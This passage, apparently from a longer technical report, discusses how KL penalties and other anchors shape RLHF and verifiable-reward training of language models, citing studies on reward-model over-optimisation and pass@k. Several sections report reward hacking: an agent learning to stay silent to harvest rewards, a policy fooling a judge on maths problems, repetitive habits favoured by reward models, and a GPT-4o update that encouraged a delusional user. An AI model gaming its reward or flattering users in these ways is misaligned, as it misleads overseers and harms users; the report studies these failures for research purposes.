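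The comparison probably overstates the weakness of imitation, because only half of the 18 sessions included the expert. It still shows that human data can be more useful for predicting the user than for determining the assistant's actions. The task also had an unusually reliable reward, because Laidlaw and colleagues could compare every block with the plan during training. The simulated user therefore had to behave like a person but never had to judge whether the help was good.

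## Language models trained on human preferences: an anchor that blocks the good and admits the bad

The Minecraft assistant could learn from an exact reward because the researchers had the plan of the house. There is no exact measure of a good letter of condolence or a clear explanation of inflation, so a chatbot's designers have to ask people which answers they prefer, train a model to predict those preferences, and hope the predictions hold for answers unlike the ones people compared. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its standard protection against bad predictions is the KL penalty.

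### From comparisons to a policy

InstructGPT, described in the first section, was trained in the usual way. It first learned to imitate written answers, then went through reinforcement learning using a reward model trained on people's choices, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model.

Most reward models use the same formula that D-REX applied to its automatic rankings. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change these percentages.

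The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how programmers usually apply the two parts of the objective. The reward arrives once, at the end of the answer. The penalty applies to each token (a word or part of a word) and equals β times the logarithm of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Small changes therefore add up. Making each of 100 tokens 10% more probable adds a total penalty of about 9.5β, the same as raising a single token's probability from 1 in 14,000 to 1.

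Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones, on the same measure. An over-optimised model scores higher on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what people want. One of Lambert's examples is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model encouraged a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

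### Finding the peak

Measuring where true quality starts to fall would take a very large number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score as training went on.

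They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gold score, measured as a gain over the original policy:

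Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast real quality improves at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

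Setting the slope of the gold score to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The gold score under best-of-n then peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. A better reward model that halved b would move the peak to 16 nats and double the peak gold score. A cap of 4 nats would be ideal for the first reward model but would lose a quarter of the gain available with the second. The right strength for an anchor therefore depends on the quality of the reward model, which the divergence does not measure.

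In the experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not help, but collecting four times as many did. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

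One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n sampling chose:

| Samples | Answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gao and colleagues point out that individual questions are noisier than the average. But the table also shows a weakness in the design, because the gold model scored "pothole" above the right answer, "sponge". They acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

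Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average. Quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

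### What the penalty added

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one, at various strengths, did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so they describe its effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping". The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

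Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update can move from the most recent policy. That limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why. Lambert is more favourable to the penalty, saying that a higher one reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance but may require more training steps. If Gao and colleagues are right, the penalty only determines how far the policy moves and doesn't improve the policy's answers at any given distance. Designers who could measure true quality would then do just as well by stopping training at the right time.

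Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Its formula explained 97–99% of the variation in results from a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In a test on human preferences described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues split a dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on one reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

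KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and that a small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with little divergence.

### How the silent teacher spent its budget

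The silent teacher from the first section made this kind of change. Cohen and colleagues rewarded it for positive replies from a simulated student, and it learned to say almost nothing.

They first tried the usual penalty on each token but could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised that budget to 10 or 20 nats.

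Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The teacher used much of its budget on its first few replies, and staying silent after that used little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also learned to use single instead of double line breaks, which fitted more student replies, and so more rewards, into each conversation.

Cohen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of transcripts. The base model is Mixtral before this training:

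| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, but readers can easily check this verdict against the transcripts, in which a student says "I didn't want to bother you" and the teacher does not respond.

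When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat teacher and more frequent for the 20-nat one. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token. The average can make a limit look strict, since 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token.

### Why an imitator leaves room for simple behaviour

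A predictive model gains very little by ruling things out. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Assigning a 0.1% chance to an event that never occurs adds only about 0.001 nats to the loss each time, whereas assigning it zero makes the loss infinite if the event occurs even once. A good predictor therefore keeps some probability on anything it has no evidence against.

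A language model has the least evidence about new situations. A model trained on thousands of lessons may have no record of what teachers do when a student sends a string of empty messages. It has to predict without that evidence, and simple patterns are good predictions because so many things in the world follow them. "Keep saying nothing" is an extremely simple pattern. Reinforcement learning can then find such a possibility and make it the agent's normal behaviour.

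Cohen and colleagues' theorem, outlined in the first section, quantifies this. An ideal predictor can't rule out demonstrators who change their behaviour after some unprecedented event, because describing the change takes only a small addition to a program that fits their past. Each bit of that addition halves the initial weight the predictor gives the program. If the addition is L bits long, a policy that follows the new behaviour diverges from the predictor by at most about 0.69·L nats.

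An addition of 14 bits would fit within a limit of 10 nats, but 14 bits is less than two letters of ordinary text. An addition of 100 bits might take as many as 69 nats. The theorem therefore does not show that a strict limit over an agent's whole lifetime would fail. But at an average of 0.04 nats per token, the total reaches 69 nats after about 1,700 tokens.

The experiment tested only part of this argument. The theorem also relies on high-reward policies being simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for an unrelated reason, so the result supports the claim that agents can exploit the probability an imitator assigns to simple behaviour, but not the claim that high-reward policies are simple.

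### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It considers several plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. Here is an example with three models of a teacher:

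| | Explains | Asks a question | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Model C | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 8% | 0% |

The imitator asks for help the remaining 22% of the time. It gives silence zero probability, so any policy that ever stays silent has infinite divergence from it and exceeds any finite divergence budget.

If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the real demonstrators do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. This guarantee does not hold for an ordinary imitator. To make it likely that the correct model stays in the plausible set, the designers must keep models that currently look fairly improbable, which leads to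 more disagreement and more requests for help. Those requests become rare in the long run, since an earlier result by Cohen and colleagues implies that the chance of asking can exceed 1%, or any other fixed level, only a finite number of times.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing them may be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend this where failure could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

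This anchor is also stricter about good behaviour. In the example, Model A alone is enough to rule out silence, and it could equally rule out a brilliant explanation that it predicts no teacher would give. The agent would ask for help instead, but a person can only supply the explanation if they know it. Cohen and colleagues concede that their paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance", but they offer a route to behaviour that is "non-catastrophic" and still somewhat better than human.

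### Distance from the wrong thing

An ordinary anchor can also lower quality because it measures distance from the starting policy, while the reward model is reliable near its own training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next token in the preference data, then used it to sort answers from an RLHF run by whether they contained any token with no support in that data. On supported answers, the reward model agreed with a gold model about 75.9% of the time, roughly as often as on its test set. On unsupported answers, it agreed only 58.1% of the time, not much better than chance. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

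A KL penalty discourages improbable answers, but the danger comes from answers that were never judged. Dai and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore keeps the policy from searching all of the region where the reward is reliable. Their method instead gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and does not change the values of other tokens, much like the pessimistic methods for logged decisions. It still rules out any improvement that uses an unsupported token.

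*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that a KL penalty can help or harm depending on what training would do without it. The paper studied automatic rewards that accept some wrong answers along with the right ones. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers. In one setting, training was improving on that mix, and raising the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In the worst setting reported, the trained policy's accuracy was zero, so the starting mix would have been better.

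### A reference that moves

Designers can also let the reference change during training. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, point out that standard RLHF keeps each new policy close to both the starting model, through the KL penalty, and the current policy, through PPO's limit on each update. As training moves the current policy away from the starting model, fewer policies are close to both.

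They replaced this arrangement with two KL penalties, one for each, with weights αβ and (1 − α)β. Together these are equivalent to a single penalty towards a blended reference:

reference(y) ∝ π_start(y)^α · π_current(y)^(1 − α)

Suppose a good answer had a probability of 0.1% under the starting model and has reached 10% under the current policy. With α at 0.5, its probability under the blended reference is about 1%. The penalty for making the answer certain would be 4.6β instead of 6.9β, so the anchor is weaker for behaviour that training has already reinforced.

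He and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 test prompts that asked for helpful answers. A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the results:

| Method | Wins against starting model | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 80.9% | – |
| Two penalties | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two penalties plus PPO's limit | 90.4% | 60.4% |

It is less clear that moving the reference caused the gain. If training settles, the current policy stops changing and the penalty for departing from it disappears, leaving only the penalty for departing from the starting model, with weight αβ. The moving reference therefore has the same final optimum as a fixed one with a weaker penalty, and some of the gain could come from the weaker penalty.

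He and colleagues also found that their methods achieved higher reward than standard PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model, which a weaker penalty alone would not obviously do. But Gao and colleagues found that an ordinary KL penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, without a measurable gain in the gold score. The evidence for a real improvement therefore depends on the judge.

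*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for moving the reference. In training on summaries, the researchers periodically replaced the reference with the current policy, a technique called a reference reset, and the reward model was more accurate on the resulting policy's answers. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses resets, in reasoning training.

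### Can a judge model confirm the gain?

With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the difference. The judge also didn't supply the training reward, so the policy had no direct way to learn the judge's weaknesses.

But a judge and a reward model may make the same mistakes. Both learn from human text and preferences, and both may favour long, confident or neatly formatted answers. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that small models, and models with small KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as length. Changing the anchor can therefore change how much answers rely on features a judge may overvalue. In the same paper,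 correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a slightly larger model as the judge. The judge had access to the correct answers, but the small model learned to fool it, and its true performance collapsed. Training against a judge tests it harder than having it judge a finished model once, as Qwen did, but the result shows that even access to the correct answers doesn't make a judge reliable.

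Several different judges give better evidence than one, and blind comparisons by real users would be better still. Users can be misled too, but their preferences are closer to what the training is meant to satisfy.

Even with a perfect judge, a higher win rate wouldn't answer this report's main question. He and colleagues argue that the moving reference lets the policy reach good answers to which the starting model gave very little probability. But if the starting model gave an excellent answer one time in five and the trained model gives the same answer nine times in ten, the trained model will win most comparisons without doing anything new. To test their claim, the researchers would need to measure how probable the winning answers were under the starting model.

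### Limiting damage or repairing the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". It limits how much harm a faulty reward can do but "does not repair the proxy itself". The three replies in the first section support their point. No value of β gave the improved reply a probability above about 5%, while correcting the exploit's score raised that probability to about 96%.

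The argument for the penalty is that it doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with the reward. Repairing the reward requires that knowledge, or at least an assumption about what the errors look like. Wang and colleagues assume that the errors for each prompt add up to no more than a fixed budget. They then minimise the worst possible regret within that budget, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same corrected rewards.

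In the earlier example, three replies have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the error budget is 2. A standard cautious method, which maximises the worst possible reward, splits its probability evenly between the top two replies. Minimising regret gives the top reply 75% and the next 25%, because it makes more use of the proxy's ranking. If the proxy is right, this raises the average true reward from 2.5 to 2.75. But if the top reply is an exploit with a true reward of 1, it lowers the average from 1.5 to 1.25. Wang and colleagues prove that their regret-minimising method does at least as well as the standard one when the proxy ranks the replies correctly, so their proof does not cover exploits, which the proxy ranks too high.

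They tested the methods on a language model with half a billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. These are the highest gold scores, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold score | KL divergence at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 0.96 | 42.2 |
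| Maximising worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Two of the more cautious methods did worse than PPO with no protection beyond its usual limit on updates. One was Dai and colleagues' method, which had beaten its rivals in their own tests, so the results may depend heavily on the implementation. The comparison had no version with an explicit KL penalty, so it can't show how much such a penalty would have hurt or helped. The winning method removes the penalty for distance from the starting model, but its error budget, which determines how far the reward is trusted, still grows with that distance.

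Ackermann and colleagues penalize steepness instead of distance, which discourages the policy from settling where a small change would greatly alter the reward. They reason that similar answers should have similar true quality, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. Their method beat a KL penalty in several experiments, but they do not show that it avoids errors that cover a broad range of similar answers.

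Fresh human feedback corrects the reward model more directly. Designers can stop optimising when the gold score peaks, train a new reward model on the new policy's answers, and repeat. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, each round can add as much gold score as the first, assuming each new reward model is as good for its policy as the previous one was for its own. They expect this pattern to stop holding after enough rounds.

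Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, correct the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every later answer and subtracts half a point for each penalty that applies.

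Without these penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the answers became repetitive. In a mental health counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Separate benchmarks showed quality rising and then falling:

| Task and reward | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
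|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with written penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with written penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But when Baldo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Kimi-K3 as the judge, the final advantage was slightly larger.

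They also tested whether better data could fix the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which answers with the discovered bad habits lost to better answers, then trained a new policy on the new reward model. The policy's quality again rose and then fell, and it developed mostly different bad habits. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.5% and 78.6%, so the problem could not be detected from test accuracy.

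Written penalties let the policy move far from its starting point, as long as the penalty writer doesn't object to the new behaviour. But they can only address habits that have already appeared, and they depend on the writer's taste. Suppose a counselling model discovered a better way to begin a session and used it in most of its replies. The writer would see a new pattern that the reward model favoured, just as with a bad habit, and would have to recognise that this one was worth keeping.

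## Training on checkable answers: does removing the anchor produce anything new?

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can replace the reward model by comparing the language model's final answer with the correct one. Tests can do the same for generated code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on such checks, usually with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Verifiers have faults, but they don't give extra reward for longer or more flattering answers. This weakens the main reason for an anchor, and several training recipes have dropped the KL penalty. If the penalty was what kept language models close to familiar behaviour, models trained without it should behave in new ways.

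A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58.

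In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left out the KL penalty "to avoid constraining model learning", as the earlier recipes DAPO and Oat-Zero had done. In the NVIDIA report *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) mention another argument for leaving it out: a model learning to write long chains of reasoning naturally moves away from its starting point. They still keep a small penalty.

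Some restraint remains without the penalty because GRPO inherits PPO's limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one in each update. With the upper limit of 1.4 that Liu and colleagues used, the objective stops pushing up the probability of a token that starts at 0.1% once it reaches 0.14%, whereas a token at 50% can rise to 70%. DAPO raised the upper limit to give unlikely tokens more room to increase.

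### Counting the problems a model can solve

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that has learned to solve new problems from one that has become more reliable on old ones. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

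1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The trained models were better with one attempt, but their starting models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. These are the results of one training run without a KL penalty, on 2,000 competition problems and 821 similar ones kept for testing:

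| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

One trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while its starting model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets the limit of what this training can achieve. As further evidence, they show that the starting model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's reasoning, but they tested this on only two problems.

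The evidence that training adds nothing is stronger than the evidence that it takes something away. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, models trained with three of them scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on the new problems with 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the starting model. Most of the decline in the table comes after step 150.

By contrast, a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger model, solved more problems than its starting model did, however many attempts each was given.

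### Questions gained and lost

A small change in pass@k can hide larger changes in which questions a model solves. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models before and after RLVR one question at a time. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at the others, which covered science, logic, programming and factual knowledge. These are some of the results:

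| Trained model | Parameters | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Two identical models would also show some gains and losses, because rare successes vary between sets of samples, but the two numbers should be about equal. Chance can't plausibly explain ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses. It could explain Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 16 gains and 23 losses, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

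Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on puzzles. On hard graph-colouring problems, which ask for a colouring in which no two connected points match, its success rate with one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and its starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and its starting model solved 40%. ProRL kept an advantage on a few puzzles, including boxnet, where it solved 49% with 16,384 attempts, compared with 35% for its starting model.

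NVIDIA's ProRL model was trained with a small KL penalty. Wu and colleagues saw similar losses in models trained with DAPO, which has no such penalty, so the penalty can't be the main cause.

They also trained two copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other with DAPO. With 256 attempts, the imitator solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model was ahead with one attempt, by 41% to 36%, but behind with 256, by 55% to 67%. The worked solutions contained reasoning from outside the model, while the DAPO model learned only from its own attempts.

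### Ability or lucky guesses

With thousands of attempts, a model may get the right answer without knowing how to solve the problem. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts and would almost certainly find it within 8,192. Models don't guess at random, but faulty reasoning can still end in the right number. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the first version of ProRL solved 83.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 93.3%. The difference is three problems, so it deserves little weight.

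Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, reading every passing answer to the school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems that the models solved, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Programming gives better evidence because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. The starting models overtook the trained ones there too.

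Some of the questions in Wu and colleagues' study are easier to guess. The first version of ProRL lost 107 questions outside mathematics, and 26 of them came from a factual quiz in which GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Over 2,048 attempts, a model can offer many different names or dates, and a question counts as solved if the judge mistakenly accepts just one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances can affect results when there are many attempts.

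Even sound solutions may be too rare to count as a practical ability. Yue and colleagues point out that random text would eventually contain a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Whether the starting model "could already do it" therefore depends on how many attempts we allow. On graph-colouring puzzles with 20 points, ProRL's starting model succeeded about 2% of the time with 8 attempts and 90% of the time with 4,096. After training, the model succeeded 88% of the time with one attempt. If a program can check the answers, a user could get most of this benefit by sampling thousands from the starting model. Without a check, the user wouldn't know which answer to keep, so the training makes a large difference.

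These solutions were so rare at first that a gain like this one may count as a novel improvement. Pass@k results show that RLVR mostly promotes solutions the starting model finds occasionally, and seldom produces ones that thousands of that model's attempts would miss.

### When every answer fails

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. If every answer fails, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The reward then has no effect on the model, however many times training repeats the question. The same happens when every answer passes, but then there is less left to learn.

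If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 will contain no correct answer. When a group contains one, that answer's advantage is 3.87, more than twice the advantage each correct answer gets in a group with four of them, so a single success can have a large effect. If the model solves the problem once in a million attempts, training would need about 62,500 groups on average to find the first success.

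This limit comes from sampling, so removing the KL penalty does not remove it. When every answer in a group fails, the reward has no influence, but a KL penalty still pulls the model towards its reference. Many recipes, including DAPO and NVIDIA's, discard questions that the model always fails or always answers correctly. This speeds up training but leaves out the problems on which a new method would matter most.

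The chess network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* showed the same pattern when training corrected none of the errors for which the right move had started with a probability below 5%. AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem because every game of self-play has a winner, so the program can learn even from random play, and its opponent improves as it does. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't adjust to the model's ability. Yue and colleagues add that there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, so a language model has to start from what it learned in pretraining to have any chance of success. Most texts that depart from what it learned are nonsense and earn no reward, so the few better ones are hard to find.

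### Finding the first success

One solution is to give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) based a set of programming puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a notation for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it before. In one family of puzzles, the model must build a factory that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

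Ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. After about 100 steps this reward stopped rising, and the model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles completely. But that was enough for pass-or-fail training to work. When the researchers switched back to it, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

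This is the best evidence here that RLVR can add an ability without anyone demonstrating it. The 12,800 failures before training are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.02%, so the model may have had some chance of success, but any chance it had was too small for ordinary training to use.

The method didn't work on a harder family of puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero throughout the partial-credit stage. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were the right kind. Training first on puzzles about matching patterns led to near-complete success, while training first on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

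Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills transfer. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate exercises for features such as gravity, moving containers and several balls. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these features, compared with almost none before training. Its success rate fell with difficulty, from 50–75% on slightly harder versions to below 10% on the hardest tested. It remained near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

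Cai and colleagues used a teacher model to overcome zero-advantage groups. Their method has three rounds, each of which begins by sampling 256 answers from the student to every training problem. The teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems, ten that the student solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it can't solve in 256. The method trains the student to imitate these solutions, then trains it with GRPO on problems suited to its current level.

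Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed 538 test problems between them, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models still left 350 problems unsolved, so they also failed 38 that the starting models had solved. This is still the reverse of ProRL's result, where losses far outnumbered gains.

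The real improvement may be smaller than reported, because at least one starting score looks too low. One of the five models, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, solved only 15.2% of problems on the MATH500 benchmark in one attempt, while Wu and colleagues measured 85.0% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Something in the evaluation, perhaps a limit on answer length, seems to have lowered the larger model's score. Some of the gains may therefore come from answers that now fit within a length limit or use the expected format.

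The new ideas in this method also come from the teacher. Reinforcement learning makes them reliable and may extend them to similar problems, but Cai and colleagues say it has little basis for discovering a strategy when every attempt fails. The main comparison doesn't include a version with the same choice of problems but no teacher. No teacher would be available for a problem that no person or model can solve.

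### What the penalty preserves and holds back

Zero-advantage groups explain why the model learns to solve so few new questions in training, but not why it stops solving some it could solve before. Wu and colleagues prove that the reward alone should not cause these losses. If training only multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, as the formula for π* does with a pass-or-fail reward, pass@k could not fall for any k.

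Real training uses small samples, so when a problem has two equally good solutions, one may happen to appear more often in the first few groups. Training then makes that solution more probable, and it appears even more often in the next groups. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that as a solution becomes rarer, both its chance of appearing and its expected effect on training approach zero. They measured this effect on problems whose verifier also identifies which solution an answer uses. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward. Losing a spare solution to one problem doesn't lower pass@k for that problem, but the same method may have been the only one that worked on another.

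Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse what a KL penalty does to this process. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of points, one step at a time. Without a penalty, they prove, the variety of the model's steps is expected to keep falling, or at best stay level, even after every path it produces is valid. With a penalty of strength λ, training settles where each step either has a probability of zero or satisfies

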